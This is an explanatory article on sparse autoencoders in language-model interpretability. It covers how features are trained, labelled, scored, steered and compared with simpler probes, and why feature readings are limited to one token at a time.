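# Exploring a language model's internal states with sparse autoencoder features, and the limit of one token at a time

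## Tokens, activations and sparse features

A large language model stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and its developers don't choose what those numbers represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what they represent. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a list of perhaps four thousand numbers as the sum of fifty or a hundred "features" drawn from a learned set of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the space of those numbers, and a researcher can look at where it occurs, name it and test what it does. An SAE processes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Much recent interpretability work tries to overcome this limit.

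### How a model turns text into activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each token has a position in the text, and for each position the model looks up a starting vector. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

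h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons, which the model applies to each position separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the vector after layer 20 is the starting vector plus the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in those twenty layers. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation, which an SAE usually decomposes.

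Attention is the step that moves information between positions. An attention head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, scales the results, and turns them into weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies that sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. In "the river burst its bank", a head can carry information about "river" to "bank", so that the activation there differs from the one at "bank" in a sentence about loans. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so in "the bank of the river", the activation at "bank" contains nothing from "river".

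After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at a position by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again.

Qwen3-8B, a modest-sized open model, has 36 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 36,000 activations, or about 147 million numbers.

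### Why single neurons are hard to read

The neuron is the obvious unit to start from, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins by noting how convenient it would be if each neuron were active for only one thing, such as the colour red or left-facing curves, which would make the network easier to interpret.

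The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores many more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. Because these directions overlap slightly, a measurement along one also picks up some of any other concept that is present, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once. Their experiments with tiny networks and artificial data support this. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were usually all present, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two, with some interference.

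It is still unclear whether large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose four equally common contexts each determine a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one context, the network predicts that token perfectly but can only give equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

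The idea that concepts are directions is also an approximation. Adding a direction to an activation often changes a model's output in the expected way, and simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations. But Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, including concepts that lie on a curved surface. An SAE relies on the working assumption that a few directions from a large set add up to something close to the activation, which is a weaker claim than a full theory of how models represent things.

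### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature. The decoder adds up the feature directions in proportion to those strengths and returns a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is a matrix with one row per feature, a and b are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, so the second line is equivalent to x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with one term for each feature in the dictionary (the full set of features). The dictionaries for Qwen3-8B have about 65,000 features, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Because there are so many more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of features reconstruct an activation exactly, and accuracy alone doesn't favor a readable one. The autoencoder must therefore also be sparse,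 meaning that only a few feature strengths can be nonzero.

Bricken and colleagues imposed it through a penalty. Their SAE learns by minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and λ sets how much the strengths cost. Simply counting the active features would match the aim better, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent, the usual training procedure, no slope to follow. The sum of strengths (the L1 penalty) has a slope, along with two side effects. An SAE could cheat by making all strengths tiny and all directions correspondingly long, which is why the usual recipe fixes every direction at length 1. The other side effect is harder to remove. If one feature alone explains an activation and its right strength is s, the loss is smallest at s − λ/2, so the penalty shrinks the strengths of features that are plainly there.

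Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK rule keeps the k largest feature strengths at each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that brings unused features back into use. The researcher chooses k directly instead of searching for a λ that gives the right number of active features, and no penalty shrinks the strengths. But k is the same for every token, however much or little there is to describe.

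In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed TopK's requirement that every activation use exactly k features. During training, they process a batch of n activations together and keep the n × k largest feature strengths across the batch, so some activations get more than k features and others fewer. The number per activation ranged from one to more than 80, and the marker that opens each text was among the tokens that used the fewest. At an average of 32 active features, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on both models they tried, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. After training, they replace the selection across the batch with a fixed threshold, so a token's features no longer depend on which other tokens share its batch. They set this threshold to the average, over many batches, of the smallest strength kept.

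Another common design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of active features. That number has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximation. In the same comparison, JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma activations slightly less accurately than BatchTopK. But at the two looser sparsity settings, replacing the real activations with JumpReLU's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less, so a more accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that more of the information the model uses is preserved.

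### An example with three features

In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: a horizontal direction (1, 0), a vertical one (0, 1) and a slanted one (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no constants, and k = 1.

The activation (3, 4) gives strength 3 for the horizontal feature, 4 for the vertical one, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the slanted one. TopK keeps only the slanted feature, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. For the activation (3, 3), the strengths are 3, 3 and 4.2. TopK again keeps only the slanted feature, and the reconstruction is 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, 3.36). The error is (0.48, −0.36), which has squared length 0.36. The squared length of (3, 3) is 18, so the reconstruction leaves 2% of it unexplained.

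The activation (3, 4) in this example has two exact descriptions, as 5 of the slanted feature or as 3 of the horizontal feature plus 4 of the vertical, and sparsity decides between them. The two numbers alone don't show whether the model represents one slanted concept or two straight ones. The rule k = 1 excludes the pair. An L1 penalty would also favour the slanted feature, since the penalty is proportional to 5 for that feature and to 3 + 4 = 7 for the pair. Raising k to 2 would not help this particular SAE, because it would keep the slanted and vertical features, count the vertical part twice and return (3, 8). Real SAEs have separate encoder weights, which training can adjust to avoid such double counting.

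The same ambiguity appears at full scale. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's direction. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. They also report that when researchers train an SAE twice on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features match, although broader groups of related features are more consistent. An SAE's dictionary is therefore one workable way to divide up the activations, and a feature's absence from the active list is weaker evidence than its presence.

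For scoring a whole dictionary, the share of squared length left over is a flattering measure, since activations often have a large part in common that any method can reproduce. Gao and colleagues instead divide the error by that of a baseline which always guesses the average activation x̄:

normalized error = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 minus this ratio. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The average of the two activations above is (3, 3.5), and guessing it both times gives a total squared error of 0.5. The dictionary's total is 0.36, so its normalized error is 0.72 and its FVE is only 0.28, even though it reproduced one activation exactly and missed 2% of the other. The FVE is low because the two activations hardly differ and the dictionary misses much of that small difference.

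FVE doesn't measure whether the features make sense. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly with k = 1 by having a direction for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing from it.

### From a one-layer model to open dictionaries

Neuroscientists used sparse coding in the 1990s to break each natural image into a few basic patterns, and found that the patterns resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. Its use on language models grew quickly from the autumn of 2023. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on a model with one layer and 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Unlike most later work, they decomposed the neurons' outputs rather than the residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues had independently developed the method in *Sparse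 Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and stressed that it requires only unlabelled activations and far less computation than training the model.

Within a year, researchers were applying SAEs to production models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's on GPT-4, both in 2024. The features were often recognizable. One in Claude was active on fawning praise, and one in GPT-4 on remarks that people have flaws. Large dictionaries can contain many features that never activate, known as dead features. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were ever active. They reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their own dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4.

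To test how much of GPT-4 those 16 million features captured, Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the performance, measured against a baseline that sets the activations to zero. The researchers distrust that figure because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well by comparison. They prefer to compare the computation needed to train a model that predicts equally well. By that standard, GPT-4 running on reconstructions matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation, so the features missed a great deal of what the model uses.

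Few researchers today need to train an SAE themselves. Gao and colleagues released a set for GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind (2024) published Gemma Scope in July 2024, with hundreds of SAEs for two sizes of its open model Gemma 2, and another group released Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope's successor in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, covering both base and chat versions. Most of these SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 features and a training target of 10 or 100 active features per token. At four depths in each model, the residual-stream SAEs have up to a million features.

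*Qwen-Scope* added seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families in May 2026, the largest with 35 billion parameters. It provides a TopK dictionary for the residual stream at every layer, with k = 50 or 100 and between 32,000 and 128,000 features. Six of the seven sets of dictionaries are for base models, so researchers can use them to study only one Qwen chat model directly, the one with 27 billion parameters.

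More dictionaries are now available, but some enthusiasm for the method has cooled. The Google DeepMind team that built the largest open collection says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made basic research on tools like SAEs a lower priority. The dictionaries are still in use, and anyone can browse their features on websites such as Neuronpedia.

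## How to explore a text with features

A researcher picks a model and one of its dictionaries, runs the text through them, and gets a list of the features active at each position. Producing the list is quick, and most of the work is deciding which features matter, what they stand for, and whether the model uses them.

### Choosing a model, a layer and a dictionary

The model whose behaviour is in question is the obvious one to study, but it may have no dictionary of its own. For a chat model, researchers often use a dictionary trained on the base model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B in *AxBench* and describe it as common practice. Such a dictionary may have no features for whatever the chat training added.

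A layer near the middle of the model is a reasonable default. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained simple classifiers on activations from different depths of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and got the best results at layer 20. The best layer for steering may be earlier than the best layer for detection. Wu and colleagues steered two models at two layers each, and SAE features worked better at the earlier layer in both.

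A larger dictionary draws finer distinctions, which is not always an advantage. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) presents evidence that larger SAEs add concepts that smaller ones lack and may also learn narrower concepts composed of general ones, because using one combined feature is sparser than using two general ones. In the paper's tests of single GPT-2 features on eight labelled datasets, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that size mattered little when a classifier could use several features at once. It therefore makes sense to start with a medium-sized dictionary and move to a larger one if the first lacks a distinction the question requires.

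A less sparse dictionary describes a text more completely but takes longer to read, because more features are active on each token. L0 is the average number of active features per token. In experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, dictionaries with a higher L0 gave better classifiers. The choice of dictionary often depends mainly on whether anyone has labelled its features. For the parts of their study that needed labels, Kantamneni and colleagues used a dictionary of 131,072 features with an L0 of 114, because the public browser Neuronpedia had descriptions for it.

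### From a text to a ranked list

The model processes the text once, and the encoder turns each position's activation at the chosen layer into feature strengths. With an L0 of 114, meaning an average of 114 active features per token, a text of 300 tokens gives a list of about 34,000 entries. Bricken and colleagues published every active feature on every token of 25 texts for their small model. For a larger model, nobody reads such a list from top to bottom, so how it is ranked largely determines what a researcher sees.

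The simplest way to rank features is by how strongly they activate at one position, which works when the question is about a single word. But some features are active on a large share of all text and rank near the top everywhere. Researchers can identify and discount these using the density listed on Neuronpedia, which is the share of tokens on which a feature is active.

Finding the topic of a whole text requires a different measure. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, compute the share of a text's tokens on which each feature is active. This measure ignores how strongly a feature is active, but a feature active on a third of the tokens probably reflects the topic more than one that is strongly active on a single word.

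Often the best ranking comes from a comparison. A researcher who wants to know what changes when a user sounds upset can write two sets of prompts that differ in that respect. Kantamneni and colleagues rank features in this way, by the score

|average strength of feature i in set A − average strength of feature i in set B|

Features equally active on both sets cancel out, which removes most of the common ones. Any accidental difference between the sets, such as in length or punctuation, remains.

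### Two ways to label a feature

To label a feature, a researcher can run the model over a large collection of text, keep the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature that was active on a text about clashes between Blues and Greens in Constantinople, another about the Eastern Roman Empire, and French and Spanish passages that mention the empire. The label "Byzantine Empire" fits all of them, including those that don't contain the word "Byzantine".

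A language model usually labels the features, because nobody can label 100,000 of them by hand. The model receives passages with a feature's strength at each token and writes a short description of the feature. Neuronpedia uses a version of a method that OpenAI published for neurons. Since May 2025, the labelling model in one variant has also received the tokens that the feature promotes.

The tokens a feature promotes are the other source of labels. The dot product of the feature's direction with a token's row in the model's final matrix shows how much the feature would raise that token's score if it acted on the output directly. This calculation requires no text, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it tends to be more informative for features near the end of the model.

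The two methods can disagree. Neuronpedia's label for a feature at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B concerns positive sentiments and recommendations, but the feature's top promoted tokens are fragments of code and Cyrillic words. Both results can be accurate, because a feature in the middle of a model can act mainly through later layers. The disagreement is harder to explain for a GPT-2 feature whose automatic label is "JavaScript code snippets for creating image galleries" but whose promoted tokens include "2017", "UK" and "Corbyn".

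Automatic labels can also disagree. One feature in Gemma 2 2B has four labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini wrote two, one about positive descriptions and the other about numerical quantities and statistics. Two Gemini models wrote "Superlative adjectives followed by nouns" and "most notable aspects or instances". The feature promotes plural nouns such as "items", "things" and "jobs", which could follow phrases like "one of the best". This suggests that the Gemini labels are more accurate. For another feature, the label field contains a message from the labelling model that it found no activations in its examples.

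### The living room feature

Feature 122774 in the layer-20 dictionary of Gemma 2 9B looks easy to interpret. Three language models labelled it for Neuronpedia, and all three labels mention living rooms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". The tokens it promotes include "lounge", "sofa", "couch", and the German and Chinese words for living room, "Wohnzimmer" and "客厅". They also include "InputDecoration" and "BoxDecoration", two names from program code. The feature has a density of 0.005%, which means it is active on one token in 20,000. Neuronpedia's sample for this dictionary has 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, so the sample should contain roughly 160 active tokens.

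Kantamneni and colleagues tested this feature on sentences that did or did not contain the phrase "living room". They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The feature alone reached 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 when they were translated into French. The researchers then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French.

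The label is therefore accurate for English passages but wrong for a French sentence about a living room. Someone exploring a French novel with this dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the room. They would not have noticed the problem from the promoted tokens, which include German and Chinese words. The label probably omits the restriction because it is based on passages from the Pile, a mostly English text collection.

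### Scoring the labels

The oldest automatic method for scoring a label is simulation. A language model reads the label and a passage, then predicts how active the feature will be at each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers introduced the method for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8. The paper also notes that a high score may reflect the simulating model's skill at spotting patterns as much as the label's quality.

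Detection is an easier task, in which a judge model reads the label and several passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fall on the tokens where the feature was active. Detection tests whether the label matches the feature's general topic, and fuzzing also tests whether it matches the location. Neither tests how the feature affects the language model's output, so some researchers steer the feature and check whether the new text fits the label.

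All these scores depend on the passages in the test. The living room label would score very well on English text. A harder test would include translations, paraphrases and near misses, such as a sentence about a living wage.

Jørgensen and Hansen replace the labelling model with human tags. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B, where users had tagged posts with words such as "baseball". A feature counts as detecting a post if it is active on more than a certain share of its tokens. The researchers then look for the tag that best matches the posts it detects, using the score

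2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature detects, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts it detects. With c = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Their c depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts it is about 10, so a false detection counts ten times as much as a miss. They chose this setting because it led to better labels. They suspect that users often don't tag topics they mention only briefly, and the heavy penalty makes the method rely on posts in which a topic is prominent.

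### Steering and ablation

A label that fits the input still leaves open whether the model uses the feature. To find out, a researcher changes the feature's strength and lets the model continue. Jørgensen and Hansen use a common method called clamping, which sets the feature f to a chosen strength α at every token. They first compute the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, then decode the altered strengths z′, and add the error back:

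x′ = x̂(z′) + e

Without e, the experiment would also remove everything the dictionary fails to capture, and the researcher couldn't tell which change had mattered. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

where z_f is the feature's original strength and d_f its direction. In the earlier example with two numbers, the activation (3, 3) had a strength of 4.2 on the slanted feature (0.6, 0.8). Clamping that feature to 10 gives (6.48, 7.64). Ablation is the case α = 0, which leaves only the error, (0.48, −0.36).

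Steering a feature upwards shows what it can cause the model to do. In Google DeepMind's demonstration for Gemma Scope 2, a model that normally replies that it has no personal preferences talks about plundering for treasure once the researchers activate a set of "pirate" features. This does not show that the model relied on those features in any ordinary conversation. Ablation tests that more directly, because it removes a feature that was active and measures the effect. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the concept may be spread over several features or later layers may make up for the missing one.

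The size of the change also matters. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths from 100 to 575, and call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model. Wu and colleagues found that with every steering method they tried, stronger interventions made the model worse at following its instructions. Adding a random direction of the same length is a useful control, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb the output.

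### Tracing an output with attribution graphs

Ablating features one at a time is slow when hundreds are active, and it doesn't show how they affect one another. Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace these effects across layers. The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use sparse features to predict a block's output from its input. It also keeps the attention weights fixed at the values they had on the prompt.

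With those weights fixed, the direct effect of feature A on a later feature B is A's strength times the dot product of A's direction with B's encoder direction. If A has strength 4 and the dot product is 0.5, A contributes 2 to B's input. If that input totals 5, A accounts for 40% of it. The researcher starts from the token that the model predicted, finds the features that contributed most to its score, then finds what contributed to those, and continues back to the input tokens. Removing the weak connections leaves a graph of manageable size. Each feature node represents one feature at one position, so a feature active on six tokens can appear six times. Separate error nodes represent the part of the activation that the transcoders fail to reproduce.

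Peng and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers used such methods to study which concepts a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem, and which it represents while adding numbers. The features they found include "Rabbit" and "Something that ends in 'it'". The word "rabbit" fits both, as one would expect if the model were preparing a rhyme.

Fixing the attention weights limits what an attribution graph can explain. Feldhus and Kopf reproduce a well-known circuit that other researchers had traced by hand in GPT-2 small. It completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should answer "Mary", and it finds her name using several groups of attention heads. An attribution graph can show that information from "Mary" reached the last position, but not why the heads attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which is the more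 interesting part of the task. A graph also describes only one prompt in a modified copy of the model, so its main connections need to be checked by steering or ablation in the original. Feldhus and Kopf add that no one has yet solved the problem of automatically explaining an arbitrary large circuit in writing.

### How faults in a dictionary show

Feature splitting is the easiest fault to notice. Several features have nearly the same label, but each is active on a different part of the concept. Each feature's page on Neuronpedia helps to find them by listing the features with the most similar directions.

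Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace some splitting to the shape of the concept. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. A ring needs two dimensions, but an SAE feature has only one direction. If an SAE can use only one feature for each month, with a positive or negative strength, it needs 16 directions to keep the error under 10% everywhere on a circle, and 32 to keep it under 5%. If it can use two features at once, two directions reproduce the circle exactly. But Dalili and Mahdavi prove that with the L1 penalty, extra directions lower the loss even when two are enough. The proof does not cover TopK.

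One SAE variant uses small groups of directions as its features. Among the units that responded to month names, two groups carried 67% of the total strength, while the top 12 features in an ordinary SAE carried 28%. The variant also showed less absorption, but it reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately at a matched budget.

Absorption is harder to see because the general feature is inactive on an example that clearly belongs to it. For instance, the feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short". A researcher can look for such cases by training a linear classifier for the general concept on the original activations, then collecting the tokens where the classifier is positive but the feature is inactive. If a more specific feature with an overlapping direction is active on those tokens, absorption is the likely cause.

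If the same classifier detects a concept reliably but no feature or small group of features does, the activation contains the information but the dictionary has no usable entry for it. Jørgensen and Hansen stress that a dictionary is not guaranteed to be complete, and they expect training to favour common topics because these contribute most to the reconstruction error. A dictionary can also contain dead features, such as one on Neuronpedia with a density of 0.000% and no known activations.

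The residue e contains some of what the dictionary misses. Its length is easy to compute at each position, and if it is large at the word under study, the feature list there is incomplete, however sensible it looks. Replacing x with x̂ at that position then shows whether the missing part affects the output.

Finally, a finding may depend on the dictionary used, because dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Repeating the analysis with another dictionary can check for this. For Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 31 also has a living room feature, but its density is 0.081%, about 16 times higher than in the first dictionary, and it strongly promotes the words "living" and "dining". One of its labels is the broader "references to living spaces". Both dictionaries support the claim that the model represents living rooms, but the exact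 boundaries of the feature differ. Because the layer and the dictionary size both changed, we can't tell which is responsible for the difference.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If features are good units for describing a model, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each text, they took the activation of Gemma 2 9B at the last token. They trained some classifiers on the activation itself, using logistic regression and four other standard methods. They trained others on SAE features, using logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

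To make the comparison fair, the researchers imagined someone who picks the best classifier on validation data and then applies it to new examples. They measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, this person chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected features to help more when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong, but on average the features did not. On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, including the living room translations, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

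Using only the last token can miss features that are active elsewhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each feature's maximum over all tokens, SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of a sample of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the ordinary classifiers combine tokens too.

Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels, which should favour SAEs. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote training texts and harder test texts, some of which used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.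 The table gives averages across the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activation of texts with the concept, subtracts the average of texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs only 144 labelled examples and almost no computation, yet it beat SAE features at both detection and steering. Poor feature labels caused much of the shortfall in detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automatic labels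 lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, and the improved detection only matched a classifier that counts words.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAE steering deserved a better test. They took the feature-tag pairs from their Stack Exchange method, kept those that also passed a test of likely steering ability, and chose the steering strength separately for each pair. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. Using 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels gave results close to the original low scores. Dropping the test of steering ability made only a modest difference, so tags matched to features by correlation alone usually also described what the features caused.

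This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that poor labels made them hard to find, but weaker evidence that SAEs rival fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues set the concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only those that closely matched a feature. Their concepts were also simpler, and prompting also did better on them. The LoRA figures come from the original benchmark, which used different concepts and slightly different layers.

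### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher specifies the concept at the start. A classifier trained on the original activation has an advantage in detection, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. Prompting has an advantage in steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. An SAE should be more useful when the researcher doesn't know the concept in advance and is trying to find it, for example when asking which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

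To answer such a question, a researcher computes feature strengths for thousands of headlines, selects the features that best predict the clicks, and reads their labels. Peng and colleagues cite work of this kind on news headlines and on partisanship in speeches to the US Congress. The features include protests, economic inequality and "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". These ideas are familiar, and are unknown only in the sense that the researcher couldn't have named them beforehand as the answer.

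Two cases from Kantamneni and colleagues test this argument. In a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, they noticed that one feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and was frequently right. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature mainly active on punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82 in distinguishing the two. This led them to discover that, by an accident of the dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

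In both cases the researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression would have led to the same discovery. In the second case, they ran the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found it responded most to punctuation. The feature was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences in the grammar data, perhaps because the classifier had learned from the labeling errors.

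Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that SAEs have a more general advantage. A classifier trained to distinguish two sets of texts yields one direction, which may mix several causes, while an SAE yields a list of separate candidate features that are often already labeled. A search through 100,000 features will turn up some that match by chance, so each candidate then needs testing on texts not used in the search.

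## Why a feature reading covers one token at a time

Every feature list described so far comes from separate calculations at each position in a text. The phrase "one token at a time" covers three different limits of SAE readings. The position limit is that a reading uses the activation at only one position. The vocabulary limit is that a reading can only use items from a fixed set, which for an SAE is its dictionary. The relation limit is that a list of active items doesn't show how they are connected.

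Suppose a model reads "The dog chased the cat into the living room", and an SAE lists features for dogs, cats, chasing and living rooms at the word "room". The encoder produced this list without access to the activations at "dog" and "cat" (the position limit). The list could include chasing only because the dictionary has a feature for it (the vocabulary limit). The list also doesn't show which animal chased the other (the relation limit).

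### Concepts with longer names

An SAE feature can stand for a concept that has no one-token name. The living room feature in Gemma 2 9B stands for a two-word phrase, and many features stand for something that has no short name. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an ordinary SAE with 32,768 features on the activations of a Qwen chat model. A language model labelled one of the SAE's features "Metaphor, analogy, and simile contexts across languages" and another "Academic paper abstracts and methodology descriptions in research writing".

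A feature can represent a name that spans several tokens, such as "living room", because neither the encoder nor the decoder uses the token vocabulary, whereas some lenses can only return single tokens. But the length of a name affects where its feature can be active. A living room feature can't be reliable at "living", because the model has not yet processed "room" and the next word could instead be "wage".

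An SAE's dictionary limits its vocabulary and doesn't change after training. If a concept has no feature of its own, the SAE can only represent it through a combination of other features or leave it in the reconstruction error. Choosing 50 features from a dictionary of 65,000 gives more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible combinations, but only single features have labels, so the researcher has to work out what a combination means.

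### Lists without connections

The list gives little help with that, because the decoder only adds up feature directions. If "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" activated the same features with the same strengths, their reconstructions would be identical. A model has to distinguish these sentences to continue them sensibly, so their activations presumably differ. The difference must then appear in the feature strengths, additional features or the reconstruction error.

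A dictionary could have separate features for a dog that bites and a dog that is bitten. With 10,000 nouns, this would take 20,000 features for a single verb, and covering every pair of biter and bitten would take 100 million. Dictionaries of the usual size have room for only the most common combinations. Attribution graphs connect features, but the connections show how much one feature contributed to another inside the model rather than who bit whom.

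*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) tested SAEs on relations that exist only within one text. The researchers placed nine words on a 3 × 3 grid and produced a sequence of 500 tokens by moving at random between neighbouring words. A model can learn which words are neighbours only from the sequence. When the researchers projected the activations of Gemma 2 2B onto two dimensions, the grid was visible, but the same projection of SAE feature strengths showed it only in part. They also used SAE features to replace the representation at the last token with that of another word on the grid, but this didn't make the model predict the other word's neighbours. The activations therefore contained the relations, and the SAEs lost some of them.

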